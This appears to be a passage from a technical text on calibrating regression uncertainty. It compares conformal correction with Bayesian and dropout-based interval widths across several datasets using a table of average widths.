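In the earlier mean-field example with two clusters of data, the 95% interval between the clusters was at most ±0.34, where about ±1.97 was needed. Conformal correction multiplies all widths by the same number. Few held-out points fall in the gap, so $\hat e$ depends almost entirely on the clusters, and the interval in the gap stays far too narrow.

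### Is the Bayesian part still needed?

If conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any predictor, the weight posterior may seem unnecessary. Kuleshov and colleagues observe that their map needs only the distance from a point forecast. On one data set in Moudiki's *conformalization helps weak models* (2026), linear regression with conformal correction covered as many outcomes as boosted decision trees. However, its interval score was 19% worse than that of the boosting program LightGBM, because its intervals were wider.

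The reply is that a good $s(x)$ gives narrower intervals where data are plentiful and wider ones where they are not, instead of one width for everyone. Corrected intervals allow a fair test of this, since all the methods then have about the same coverage and only the widths differ. These are the average widths from Dewolf and colleagues after correction:

| Data set | Ordinary network, constant width | Dropout | Dropout with learned noise | Deep ensemble |
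|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Schools | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Robot arm | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.62 |
| Crime rates | 2.02 | 1.81 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Property prices | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Letting the interval width vary with the input cut the average width by about a fifth on the crime and property data and by almost nothing on the other three datasets. Most of that reduction came with the learned noise, which a network with fixed weights can also provide. Using only the spread of dropout's outputs to vary the widths narrowed the intervals by 11% on the crime data and 2% on the property data, and widened them on the concrete data.

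The case for GVI's weight posterior is therefore strongest where training inputs are sparse, because there is little data there for learning the noise and the spread of the network's outputs should grow. Random splits contain few such cases, so a better test would correct the intervals of a GVI network and an ordinary network with learned noise on the same held-out data, then compare their coverage on the cases farthest from the training inputs.
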